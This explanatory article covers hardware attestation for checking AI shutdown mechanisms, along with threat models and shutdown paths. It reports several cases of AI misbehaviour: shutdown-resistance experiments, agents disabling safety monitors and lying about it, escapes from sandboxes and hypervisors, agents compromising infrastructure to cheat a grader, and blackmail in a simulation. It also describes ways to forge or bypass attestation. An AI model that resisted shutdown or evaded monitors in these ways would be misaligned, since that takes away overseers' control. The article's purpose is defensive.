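# Verifying that an AI system's shutdown mechanism is intact using hardware attestation

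## What a shutdown mechanism is and what attestation can say about it

A shutdown mechanism for an AI system, which policy papers often call a kill switch, is the equipment and software that let an operator stop it. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) compares it with the safety systems that halt a process at a refinery or chemical plant when conditions turn hazardous. An AI kill switch is seldom one physical object. *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (Axios, 2026) points out that strong AI systems have no single off switch because they run across many computers at once, and that companies are building layers of software to detect trouble, stop the agents and take away the computers they need. One working example is OpenAI's *Control Room*, a central system that halts the output of the company's research models within 35 seconds of a decision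 to stop a job.

A successful test of the off-switch shows only that it worked at the time of the test. Afterward, an engineer may push an update, an intruder may swap one program for another, or the AI system may interfere with the software that oversees it. The operator can repeat the test, but this interrupts work, and code that someone altered on purpose can work correctly whenever it detects a test. Hardware attestation gives the operator another kind of evidence about whether the tested code is still installed. The machine's hardware signs a report of the code it has loaded, and the operator compares that report with a record of the code that passed the test.

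"Attestation" here means only a signed statement from hardware about which code a machine has loaded. The word is used more broadly in AI governance. For example, RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* applies it to assurances about a model's performance, fairness or robustness.

### Three claims inside "intact"

People who call a shutdown mechanism intact usually mean that the installed program is still the one the operator approved, that a stop command can reach it, and that the AI system stops when the program acts. Any one of these claims can be false while the other two are true.

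In September 2026 an internal research model at OpenAI found a gap in the restrictions on its training environment and contacted an outside chatbot. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown did not happen, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. The article gives no sign that anyone had tampered with the shutdown code. If the code was exactly what OpenAI had approved, an attestation report made during those hours would have been clean even though the model was still running.

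A shutdown order can be carried out without stopping the AI system. For example, a utility could cut a data centre's electricity as soon as it was ordered to, and the system would keep running if the site had backup power. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) mentions two recent events in which data centres lost their grid connection and kept operating for this reason.

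Attestation provides direct evidence only about whether the code is unaltered. It can help a little with the rest if the machines that relay a stop command also attest their software, because the operator then knows more about the route. But a report of loaded code can't show that a network cable is in place or that a processor stopped on command. Feldgoise and colleagues include how to verify the intervention among the things to settle when issuing a shutdown order. Someone has to do that by observing the intervention's effects.

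### Measuring and signing

Attestation relies mainly on two standard cryptographic tools. The first is a hash function, which takes a file of any length and computes a short string of fixed length (256 bits for the widely used SHA-256). The same file always gives the same hash, while changing a single character gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash as the first. In practice, comparing the hashes of two programs is therefore as good as comparing the programs line by line. A hash of code or configuration, taken before the code runs, is called a *measurement*.

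The holder of a private key can use it to compute a digital signature for a message. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that this private key produced the signature and that the message has not changed since it was signed. In attestation, the private key sits inside the hardware and is called the attestation key.

A program that an intruder has altered could report its old hash, so the measurement has to come from a separate component that the program cannot tamper with. An intruder might have altered that component too, so something else must measure it in turn. This chain has to end at a component whose correct behaviour the operator assumes, called the *root of trust*. It is usually circuitry or read-only code that the maker built into the chip. Starting from the root of trust, each layer of software can measure the next as the machine powers on, a procedure called measured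 boot.

*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), which proposes a way for organisations to admit one another's AI agents, simulates a check without this separation. A monitor compares an agent's model, its tools and a hash of its system prompt (the standing instructions given to the model) with approved versions, and refuses to run the agent if anything differs. The comparison happens inside a single process, with no signed report, and the paper acknowledges that a full system would also measure the program file, its container and the host machine. The simulated check will catch a mistaken update, but without the separation, an intruder who controls the process also controls the check.

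Processor makers now sell this kind of separation for whole programs. A *trusted execution environment* (TEE) is a part of a processor that protects code and data from the rest of the machine, including the operating system, typically by encrypting whatever it sends to memory. Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP extend this protection to an entire virtual machine, called a *confidential virtual machine*. A TEE is designed to protect oversight code even from an administrator who controls the server. However, researchers have broken these protections in several ways, and a TEE does not guarantee that its code will run, because software outside it can stop giving it processor time.

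Every security claim of this sort depends on a *trusted computing base*, which is all the hardware and software that must behave correctly for the claim to hold. For a stop program on an ordinary server, the list is long and includes the operating system, the drivers, the firmware, the processor, and any hypervisor (the software that runs and manages virtual machines). *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), published by the Trusted Computing Group, an industry standards body, argues for shortening the list by using a confidential virtual machine, where the host's operating system and start-up firmware can no longer read or tamper with the protected work. The processor and everything inside the virtual machine stay on the list. The article also warns that a malicious host can still infer or influence what happens inside through side channels, which are unintended leaks, such as through timing.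 The software that guards against those leaks may then have to go back on the list.

### One exchange, step by step

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, provides the standard vocabulary and was published by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) as RFC 9334. It defines roles but does not specify which machine or organisation fills each one. For example, an operator might run a stop program on a server, and a scheduler might give the server AI work only while the stop program is the approved version.

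| Role | What it does | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces evidence about its own state | The server running the stop program |
| Verifier | Checks the evidence | A service the operator runs elsewhere |
| Relying party | Acts on the verifier's result | The scheduler |
| Endorser | Vouches for the hardware's ability to measure and sign | The chip maker |
| Reference value provider | Supplies the approved measurements | The operator's release team |

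Two things happen in advance. The chip maker puts an attestation key into the processor and issues a certificate for the matching public key. The release team hashes the version of the stop program that passed the test and gives the hash to the verifier as a *reference value*. Then the exchange runs like this:

1. The verifier picks a *nonce*, a fresh random number, and sends it to the server.
2. The server's hardware takes the measurement it recorded when the stop program loaded, adds the nonce, and signs the two together with the attestation key. The result is the attestation report.
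3. The verifier checks that the certificate leads back to the chip maker, that the signature is valid, that the nonce is the one it sent, and that the measurement equals the reference value.
4. The verifier hands its result to the scheduler, which gives the server work or withholds it.

Let *H* be the hash function, *c* the code the server loaded, *c\** the approved code and *n* the nonce. The server signs the pair (*H*(*c*), *n*), and the verifier accepts only if the signature is valid, *n* is the nonce it sent, and *H*(*c*) = *H*(*c\**).

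A bad signature or certificate means that the report did not come from genuine hardware or that someone changed it in transit. A wrong nonce suggests that an intruder saved a good report from before the tampering and is replaying it. A wrong measurement means that the server loaded different code, which may be an attack but may equally be an update that nobody told the verifier about.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a pass as evidence that the machine started with the approved software in a genuine TEE. The strength of that evidence depends on how well the maker built the TEE, how current the list of approved values is, and how trustworthy the maker's attestation service is. For the operator who ran the test last month, a match shows that the server loaded the tested version only if the release team computed the reference value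 from that version rather than a later build. The hash also covers only what was measured. If a stop program reads the addresses of its target machines from an unmeasured file, the hash will still match after someone empties that file.

A signed measurement may also be out of date. Birkholz and colleagues note that a nonce shows when the hardware signed the claims, which may be long after it collected them. A server that started thirty days ago can validly sign a thirty-day-old measurement today. They add that the machine's state might change immediately after it makes a report, so the verifier can reduce the time between the measurement and the check but can't rule out a later change.

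The RATS document describes two ways for the result to reach the scheduler. Under the passport model, the server collects a signed result from the verifier and presents it to the scheduler, perhaps several times. Under the background-check model, the server sends its report to the scheduler, which forwards it to the verifier and receives the result. An operator worried about stale results has some reason to prefer the background-check model, because the server has no stored result to reuse.

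Whichever route the attestation result takes, it has to affect a decision. In the RATS design, the relying party starts by assuming that the attester does not comply, so a missing report counts against the server. The Trusted Computing Group says that a verifier has no effect on security if it logs attestations where nobody looks. Attackers can also target the verifier, since someone who can edit the reference values can make altered code pass without touching the server's hardware. Birkholz and colleagues suggest that a relying party might require the verifier to attest its own state before accepting its results.

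Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) tried a version of this on real oversight code in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*. Their guardrail is a program that screens an AI agent's inputs and outputs. They put it inside a TEE on Amazon's cloud and had the TEE measure it before they loaded the agent. This let the agent's developer prove that the guardrail ran while keeping the agent private. Each report also included a hash of the user's message and the agent's response, which tied the proof to that response. When the team simulated tampering, changing a line of guardrail code produced a mismatched measurement in all 10 trials, and changing a byte of the report or altering the response led to rejection in all 100.

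Those perfect scores show that the team built the checks correctly, which was the aim of the tests, but not that the system would withstand an attack on the hardware or the cloud provider. The design assumes that Amazon's hypervisor measures accurately and protects the keys. The overhead looks acceptable. Making a report took about a tenth of a second and checking one took about 5 milliseconds, while running inside the TEE slowed the guardrail and the agent by 25 to 38 per cent. Renting the machine cost 18.5 times as much as renting a typical ordinary one that could run the agent, mainly because the TEE needed more memory. On a server full of AI chips, the same memory would probably be a small part of the cost.

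### Secure boot, and the quality of the code

Attestation differs from *secure boot*, though people often confuse the two. Secure boot checks each piece of start-up code for an approved signature and refuses to run anything that lacks one, but it need not report the result to anyone. Attestation lets a remote verifier find out what the machine loaded, but doesn't block anything by itself. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) draws a similar distinction between AI chips that would sign certificates of what they ran and chips that would refuse to run forbidden work. Chips that refuse would cover computers that nobody had declared to the inspectors, but they would have to be tamper-proof, and the paper identifies major technical challenges in achieving that.

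An operator can use both secure boot and attestation, and each partly makes up for the other's weaknesses. Secure boot normally accepts any version with a valid signature, including an old version with a known vulnerability, unless someone has revoked it. An attestation report identifies the exact version, but it is useful only if it prompts a response. Secure boot keeps unsigned code from starting even when nobody is monitoring the system.

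Neither one tests whether the code is good. Birkholz and colleagues write of systems verified to be in a good state "for some value of 'good'", and the verifier's policy defines that value. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of how AI agents can prove who they are, notes that a TEE will faithfully execute any code it receives. In the guardrail trial, Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe, caught 54 per cent of the unsafe ones, and about four in ten of its alarms were false. Each unsafe message it missed could still have come with a valid proof that the guardrail had run. Jin and colleagues, who ran the trial, warn developers not to advertise such a proof as proof of safety.

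For a shutdown mechanism the same gap could be worse, because operators rarely run the code at full scale. Suppose the stop program has a bug that appears only when it must halt more than a thousand jobs at once, and last month's test halted fifty. The server still sends a valid and accurate report every day, because the program that passed the test is still installed, with the bug in it. According to the Trusted Computing Group, a software hash becomes meaningful only once it is tied to something real, such as an audit. Here the audit would have to include stopping more than a thousand jobs at once.

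## Deciding which adversary the evidence must withstand

How far an attestation report can be trusted depends on who might try to fake it. Comparing hashes will catch an engineer's mistake, but someone who controls the chip maker's certificates could make an altered server look intact. Before choosing hardware, an operator therefore needs a *threat model*, which sets out the access and skill expected of an attacker.

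An employee, an intruder using an employee's account, or the AI system itself could attack a shutdown mechanism. Any of them is an *insider-level adversary* if it already has the access of a trusted employee or administrator. Planning for insiders makes sense because AI companies now give their agents code repositories, passwords and machines to work on, so an agent may not have to break into anything before it can interfere with its own oversight.

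### A ladder of access

The table lists six kinds of access, roughly from easiest to hardest to obtain. A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach. Firmware is the built-in software that starts a machine and runs its components.

| Access | What the adversary could alter | What it could forge |
|---|---|---|
| Code in a sandbox | Files and programs in the sandbox, including any oversight code there | Logs and status messages, but no signed report |
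| Administrator rights on the host | The stop program, its settings and its network connections | No false signature, though a genuine report may mislead |
| Control of the hypervisor and firmware | Any ordinary virtual machine, and the software that starts the server | Measurements that the altered firmware takes |
| Influence over the build and signing of software | The approved version itself | Nothing needs forging, because the altered code matches its reference value |
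| Hands on the machine, through a person | Cables, components and power | Signed reports, if the attacker extracts the attestation key |
| Influence over the chip maker | The root of trust | Certificates and reports for any machine |

An adversary confined to a sandbox can write a message saying that all is well, but it can't sign a report because it lacks the attestation key. The risk at this level comes mostly from running components in the wrong place. For example, if the oversight code runs in the same sandbox as the agent, the agent may be able to edit it.

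An administrator can replace the stop program, empty its list of targets or block its network traffic. But if the hardware works as designed and the chain of measurements starts below the operating system, an administrator can't make the hardware sign a hash that it never recorded. To hide the tampering, the administrator would have to do it after the measurement or submit a report from another, clean machine.

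Altered firmware is more serious because it can record false hashes for everything that loads after it, unless a lower layer measured the firmware first. An adversary that controls the hypervisor can read and change any ordinary virtual machine, but confidential virtual machines are designed to prevent this.

An adversary who can influence the build doesn't need to touch the server. If altered code gets into the version that the release team approves, the team computes the reference value from that code, and every later report matches. An adversary with physical access may be able to extract the attestation key and then sign any report they like. The chip maker could also make forged reports possible by certifying a key that sits outside any genuine chip.

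These kinds of access don't always come in this order. A release engineer may be able to change the approved code without a login on any server.

### Experiments with shutdown

Experiments can help show whether an AI agent would use its access against its own off-switch. In *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen large language models. Each model had to solve a list of maths problems, using a command to fetch each new one. Partway through, a notice warned that the next time the model used the command, it would run a shutdown script and deactivate the model. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems.

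The highest rate of interference despite an explicit instruction to leave the mechanism alone was 97 per cent, but rates varied greatly with the model and the wording of the instruction. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) gives figures for the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, which at first resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of trials. When the user's prompt told them to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Adding that shutdown should go ahead even if it interrupted the task reduced Grok 4's rate to 67 per cent, and giving the instruction priority over everything else reduced it to 2 per cent.

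Schlatter and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that models obeyed the instruction to allow shutdown less often when it was in the system prompt. Developers normally put standing rules there, so an operator who adds "always allow shutdown" to the system prompt may be putting it where models are less likely to obey it.

The main objection is that the models were finishing a task rather than preserving themselves. Nothing in the setup suggested that shutdown would do more than interrupt the work. Thorstad adds that the problem lay largely with Grok 4, and that this is one study of one task. Researchers at Google DeepMind also eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining exactly how to let the shutdown happen. These are good objections for Thorstad's purpose, which is to ask whether such results help show that AI could cause an existential catastrophe.

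A model's motive for tampering makes little difference to integrity checking. If a model overwrites a shutdown script, the script's hash changes and the script no longer stops the machine, whether the model wanted to survive or to get through its maths problems. Motive does affect how hard an adversary will try to hide the change. An agent focused on its maths problems has little reason to attack the verifier or the reference values, whereas one that plans to avoid shutdown has a strong reason to. But agents trying to finish a task can also go to great lengths, as those in the worst incident of 2026 did.

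Newer models look better on a related test. Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, inserted stop requests into recordings of agents at work and looked at what each model did next. They ran 63,000 tests on seven models, including Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and gave the models a way to check that a request carried the operator's signature. Overall, models failed to comply in 0.8 per cent of tests on one set of programming tasks, 3.6 per cent on a set of command-line tasks and 1.4 per cent in sessions recorded from real developers. The highest rate for any one model was 11.7 per cent, for the open-weight Qwen 3.8 27B on the command-line tasks. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol never exceeded 0.3 per cent.

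Much of that good behaviour depended on the signature check. When the team sent the same requests as unverified plain text, Fable 5's rate on the command-line tasks rose from 0 to 23 per cent. Some models also kept working after the check had confirmed the request was genuine, which accounted for 60.8 per cent of the failures in the developer sessions. The models' most common stated reasons were that the request looked suspicious, that the task took priority, or that the work was nearly done.

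Biyani and colleagues asked models to stop and counted refusals, while Schlatter and colleagues gave models a mechanism that the models could subvert, so the difference between their figures doesn't show a fall from 97 per cent to almost nothing. A model that ignores a request alters no code, so attestation can't detect the refusal. If stopping depends on the model's agreement, the operator needs a mechanism that works without it.

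### Agents that switched off their monitors

Outside the laboratory, AI agents have removed oversight code. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) describes two cases from internal coding jobs that OpenAI disclosed that October. On 3 October, an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol switched off safety alerts meant for OpenAI's security team while fixing a testing system. It had been told not to send messages on the workplace chat app, and it apparently interpreted this instruction as covering the alerts. Three days later, an agent running on GPT-6 Astra removed its own monitor while copying code from another project, then told the programmer that it had not done so.

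OpenAI had also seen several agents launch software with monitoring switched off. The company doesn't yet know whether the models were following instructions too eagerly or tend to evade monitoring. Based on a new suite of alignment tests, it describes GPT-6 Astra as better aligned than its predecessor. That may well be true on average, but it offers little assurance here because a monitor fails if even one agent removes it once.

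Both agents seem to have used the access that came with the job, as a human insider would, and nothing in the published account suggests that either broke in anywhere. Attestation could have helped if a scheduler had refused to run any software whose report didn't match the monitored version. The copied project would then have failed the check, whatever the agent told the programmer. It would have caught the switched-off alerts only if the measurement covered that setting.

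### How far up the ladder agents have gone

Escapes from sandboxes are no longer rare. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work on a problem for very long periods. In an internal test, it was told to post its results only to an internal channel, but the public benchmark it was working on said to post them elsewhere. Where earlier models had given up, this one spent an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox, found one and posted the results publicly. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Meta have reported similar escapes in their own tests.

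OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the clearest case of agents going from a sandbox to administrator rights, which occurred in July 2026. Several models, led by one that OpenAI never meant to release, were taking a hacking test under reduced safeguards and in sandboxes without internet access. The agents found flaws in an internal service that supplied software packages, then used the service to reach the internet and to exchange messages, though they were supposed to work separately. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and gained full control of at least one of its servers. By 19 July they had administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

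The agents did all this to cheat by finding solutions to the test. No OpenAI model had ever solved 93 per cent of the tasks they discussed on the message board. Most of the agents already had the answer they needed, but they wrongly believed that the grader would also check how they had got it. OpenAI's investigation makes the incident look more avoidable. When the company added the instructions and software that surround its public models, the tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. Its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Still, the first message had appeared on 12 May, more than two months before OpenAI began stopping the runs.

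Those agents probably had enough access to disable a stop program on the research cluster if they had tried. The threat model should assume that an AI adversary can obtain administrator rights, even if it starts with none.

The evidence about hypervisors comes from tests OpenAI authorised. After the July incident, the company rebuilt the environments where it trains and tests its models and had its strongest models attack them. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* lists escapes from hardened virtual machines among the findings. An escape defeats the boundary the hypervisor is meant to enforce, but it doesn't by itself mean that the agent controlled the hypervisor. None of these accounts describes an agent altering a server's firmware.

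Agents have also come close to the build process. In the July incident they gained administrator access to the package service and later obtained its signing key, which let them forge administrator credentials. OpenAI mentions no altered packages, but an adversary who wanted to put altered code on other machines would choose a service like this one, because those machines install what it supplies.

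In the same month, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, saw an agent try to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. The agent invented several identities to press the project's maintainer into approving the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI isn't sure how far the agent understood that the people it was dealing with were real. This was the most serious case in AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), which describes 19 unsanctioned actions that agents took on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs of a hacking exercise. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters, and in some runs a faulty prompt made the task look impossible without going out of bounds. More recently, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra attempts this sort of tampering in simulations more often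 than earlier OpenAI models did.

The invented identities matter for physical access too, because an AI agent needs a person to provide it. The same agent sent people messages and files to try to get them to run harmful code. *The Law of Stop* (2026) summarises an earlier Anthropic simulation that placed leading models in a fictional company and threatened them with decommissioning. The models blackmailed the executive responsible in 79 to 96 per cent of runs.

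None of these agents tried to get a technician to open a server, which goes further than pressing someone to approve code or cancel a shutdown. But technicians usually act on work orders and may never meet the people who wrote them. Anyone who can issue those orders, including an agent with access to the ticketing system, already has some physical access.

There is no comparable evidence of AI agents influencing a chip maker. The more likely adversary at that level is a state, which can put legal pressure on a manufacturer or place its own people inside the company.

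### Tests of hacking skill

The incidents show what agents did under particular conditions, some of them very lax. Controlled tests give a better idea of what agents can do when they try. In April 2026, a model completed AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network for the first time. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes tests that December on a much harder network, Zero Energy, which has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's two newest large models broke into it in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

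*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the network, with help from the security firm SpecterOps. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that it finished, but took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The models also built and repaired their own tools, something AISI hadn't seen in its earlier networks.

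The result should be discounted somewhat because AISI turned off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. The extra access is less of a flaw for an insider-level threat model, because an insider is supposed to start with some access.

A company network is also a different target from the firmware and processors that attestation relies on. OpenAI's standard comes closer to covering those targets. It rates a model "Critical" for cybersecurity if, for example, the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help. OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra that rating, and AISI considers its own results consistent with that rating for both models.

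Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a check on this from outside the company, using real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63 per cent of the easy challenges and 39 per cent of the hard ones, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14 and 17 per cent. Neither model solved any of the challenges in the top category, "Elite". It would be rash to plan on targets of that class staying out of reach, because GPT-6 Astra's successor is faster and cheaper on AISI's network, and an operator who installs servers today will probably keep them for several years.

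### Comparison with human insiders

The best-known ranking of attackers in this field comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a RAND report on the theft of AI models (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024). It divides attackers into five categories by the people, time and money they can bring to an operation. The lowest is an amateur with several days and up to $1,000. The middle category covers insiders and cybercrime syndicates, and corresponds to about ten experienced professionals working for several months with up to $1 million. The highest is a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states, with about a thousand people and up to $1 billion.

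AI agents fit RAND's categories badly. By cost and time, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy belongs in the amateur category, but the model's skill is well above that level, and inside an AI company it may also start with an employee's access. The categories are based on money being a fair guide to skill, which was reasonable when getting skilled work meant paying salaries. An operator who uses them to judge an AI adversary should assess skill and access separately and give little weight to cost.

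The usual defences against human insiders only partly work against AI agents. Employers vet staff before hiring them, and the prospect of dismissal or prison deters most people, but an agent has no career to lose. Many companies also require two people to approve a sensitive change, because the second person is unlikely to be part of any plot. Two copies of the same model may not be independent in that way. In the July incident, agents that had started on separate tasks shared discoveries and divided the work among themselves, although some refused to take part.

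However, agents are easier to watch than people. A company can record everything an agent does and often read the reasoning it writes down beforehand, which is how OpenAI reconstructed much of the July incident. The agents were also conspicuous, and at one point their traffic took down the package service. A careful employee with a grudge might leave far less evidence, and can also get to the server in person.

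### The access to plan for

An operator should assume that the adversary controls the sandbox completely and has administrator rights on the host, because AI agents have already had both. The threat model should also include control of the hypervisor and firmware, because agents have broken out of hardened virtual machines and some of a cloud provider's staff have this kind of access for their work.

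A useful assumption is that the adversary can propose changes and can corrupt one reviewer or one build machine, but not all of them at once. If it controlled the whole build process, it could write the code, review it and compute the reference value, so it could get anything approved and no evidence could be trusted. For physical access, the equivalent assumption is one person with limited time beside the server, which makes the cost and duration of known physical attacks important.

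The operator has to assume that the chip maker is honest and competent, because no attestation report can show that the maker has cheated. An operator who can't accept that assumption needs a way to stop the server that doesn't rely on its processor, such as a person on site who can cut both the grid supply and the backup power.

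## Tracing the path of a stop command

After deciding which adversary to defend against, the operator needs to find everything that adversary could alter to keep an AI system running after a stop command. The stop program is only part of this. The *shutdown path* is everything a stop command passes through, from the person or monitor that issues it to the hardware that carries it out.

The operator can trace the path by following one command from the decision to issue it until the AI system stops. Each step involves the code that handles the command, the settings and records it reads, and the keys used to check whether the command is genuine. The table lists these for a typical AI company. An inference engine is the software that runs a trained model to produce output, and a job scheduler assigns work to machines. The BMC, or baseboard management controller, is a small separate computer on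 a server that can turn the server on or off or reset it.

| Part | What must be unaltered | Can commercial hardware attest it? |
|---|---|---|
| Person or monitor | The monitor's code, model and alert thresholds; the person's login | The monitor's program, if it runs in a TEE |
| Control service | Its code, its record of stopped jobs and its signing key | The code, in a confidential virtual machine, but not a record that changes all day |
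| Identity and permission systems | The list of who may stop what, and the keys that sign logins | Seldom, if a cloud provider runs them, though some hardware can attest how it stores a key |
| Job scheduler | Its code, its restart rules and its list of machines | The code, in a confidential virtual machine |
| Inference engine | Its code, including any check that a job still has permission to run | Yes, if both the processor and the AI chip support it |
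| Hypervisor | Its code and settings | Yes, through measured boot, but a confidential virtual machine's own report leaves it out |
| BMC | Its firmware, its passwords and the keys that approve updates | On some newer servers, through a separate security chip |
| Power supply | Breakers, backup generators and their controllers | Generally not, so someone has to inspect and test them |

Hardware attestation works best for code, which stays the same from one release to the next. Permissions and records are harder because they change constantly, and they can change what a system does without any change to its code. OpenAI's incident write-up *Codex, Connectors, Search, Agent, Deep Research, Custom GPTs, Project Sharing, ChatGPT Record* describes a case from October 2025, when a mistake in filling in internal data gave every business and education workspace the wrong permissions. Some features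 disappeared, and others that had been turned off came on. The disruption lasted more than two hours for most users, and recovery after that was gradual because old permissions had to clear from caches (temporary stored copies). Because the fault was in the permissions, a measurement of the program would presumably have matched its reference value throughout.

A path can also include connections that nobody meant to create. In July 2025 OpenAI deployed a faulty code change to a control cluster, a group of machines that manages the work of others. The cluster mainly handled low-priority jobs, but it was also managing some live models. One model's service suffered for about 20 minutes and ChatGPT's search for about 35. OpenAI then added safeguards to keep live models off that cluster. A map of the shutdown path based on the cluster's intended purpose would probably have left those models out.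 Drills are a better guide because the operator can switch off one part at a time and see whether a stop command still gets through.

A stop command sent along a single path arrives only if every part of that path works. The operator can add a second path, such as cutting a server's power through its baseboard management controller when the scheduler doesn't respond, but this helps only to the extent that the paths are separate. If engineers log in to both through the same identity system, a single change there could lock them out of both. Parts that every path shares therefore need the strongest evidence that they are intact.

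Sharing an identity service is awkward because another company may run it. OpenAI's *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI*, an older account of the company's setup, describes research computers on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's Entra ID service handled logins, while Kubernetes, a widely used program for managing jobs across many machines, handled scheduling and permissions. If stop commands relied on those logins, they would have depended on Microsoft's software even if OpenAI had attested all of its own.

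### OpenAI's Control Room

Control Room, which OpenAI described in November 2026, is a useful path to trace because the company has explained how it behaves when parts of it fail. OpenAI says it connects every workload that runs models on the company's research infrastructure, whether for training, evaluation or data processing.

Before a model generates output for a job, the system checks the job's identifier. To stop the job, OpenAI revokes its permission. A stop can take up to 35 seconds because the check can rely on a cached permission, and a revoked job may continue until the cached copy expires. In that time, a model that writes 100 tokens (word fragments) a second could produce 3,500 more, enough for several pages of text or many commands.

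If Control Room itself goes down, the system refuses new requests, which engineers call failing closed. Knocking out the service would stop the models, so an adversary that wants them to keep running must instead alter the check or get the service to approve a job that it should refuse. Leases, which are permissions that expire unless renewed, build on the same idea. Failing closed also means that an ordinary fault in Control Room can interrupt research across the company, which may tempt engineers to add an emergency bypass. Any bypass would belong on the list of things that must be unaltered.

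The 35 seconds begin only when someone decides to intervene. According to The Next Web (2026), as of early September, automated alerts went to researchers and security engineers, who paused the activity if they couldn't establish within 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm. In the escape later that month, the monitor took up to 15 minutes to raise an alert. If both steps took their full time, 45 minutes would pass before Control Room had anything to do, and the 35 seconds would be about 1 per cent of the total delay.

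OpenAI wants to shorten this process. Alex Goryachev, a commentator on AI governance, quotes its aim of "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues" and objects that a private company is setting both the conditions and the timetable. Full automation would also leave no person to notice that an alert looks odd, or that none has come for a week, so a stop would happen only if the monitor's code, its thresholds and its connection to Control Room were all intact.

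### What an outsider would need to see

A regulator or auditor seeking evidence about Control Room should probably start with the permission check, because that check withholds the output. They would need a measurement of the check on every machine that runs a model, along with the setting for how long a cached permission lasts. If someone changed that setting from seconds to a day, a revoked job could keep running for up to a day.

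The check must also verify that the answers it receives come from the real Control Room, so the keys it uses to do this need the same protection. The record of revoked jobs changes too often to have a reference value, but an auditor could revoke a harmless test job without warning and watch what happens.

The hardest claim to support is that the system connects *every* research workload. Even if each connected server sent a perfect attestation report, the reports would not show whether someone had left a server out. To rule out missing servers, an outsider would need an independent inventory, perhaps based on purchase records, a count of machines on site or the electricity supply.

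OpenAI has publicly described Control Room's design and speed, but outsiders can't check that description against a running server, and no attestation report for the system seems to be public. The Next Web reports that OpenAI answered questions from members of Congress about the summer's incidents but didn't send them the logs, which Representative Greg Casar called deeply concerning. Logs can expose security weaknesses and trade secrets, so a company may have fair reasons to withhold them. It would have less reason to withhold attestation reports, which contain a hash of the program rather than the program itself.

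### Blocked output, halted programs and cut power

Control Room blocks a model's output rather than halting a program or turning off a machine. Once its output stops, an AI agent can't issue new instructions, but programs it has already started may keep running. For example, if the agent had begun copying a large file to another server, the copying could still finish. The model also stays loaded in memory, ready to continue if someone restores its permission, which is convenient after a false alarm.

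Halting the program removes the model from memory, but schedulers commonly restart jobs that end unexpectedly, so the stop command must also reach the scheduler. Powering off the server stops everything running on its main processors, including anything the agent left running. It doesn't affect copies of the model elsewhere, and it erases memory that investigators might have wanted. The server's baseboard management controller (BMC) normally keeps running on standby power while the machine is plugged in.

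OpenAI has intervened at other points on the path. On 20 July 2026, after finding that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it shut down its training container service, which provided the isolated environments in which the agents' programs ran. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*, the company restored the service with restrictions, and reinforcement learning on its newest models for release paused for two weeks. Control Room acts on particular jobs, but this shutdown removed a service that many jobs needed. Doing so may be safer when nobody knows how many jobs are involved.

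The same article has figures relevant to how an outsider could confirm a stop. In August, OpenAI moved its Astra models into more secure environments because of evidence that they might have critical hacking skills. Over the following week, the number of AI chips allocated to them fell by 59.2 per cent. Other models took up about 85 per cent of the freed capacity, so the total number in use barely changed. An inspector watching the data centre's electricity meter would have noticed little. Total power use can therefore confirm that a whole site has stopped, but it is weak evidence that a single model has.

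### Why the BMC matters

When a server's software stops responding, the operator can usually still cut the power through the baseboard management controller (BMC), which has its own processor and often its own network connection. This makes the BMC a valuable second route for a stop command. However, SecurityWeek notes that administrators also use BMCs to update firmware and install operating systems remotely. Anyone who controls the BMC could replace the software that is supposed to carry out the stop, or switch a stopped server back on. Eclypsium, which sells protection for firmware and AI servers, notes that BMCs sit below the operating system and the hypervisor, where ordinary security tools don't detect intruders.

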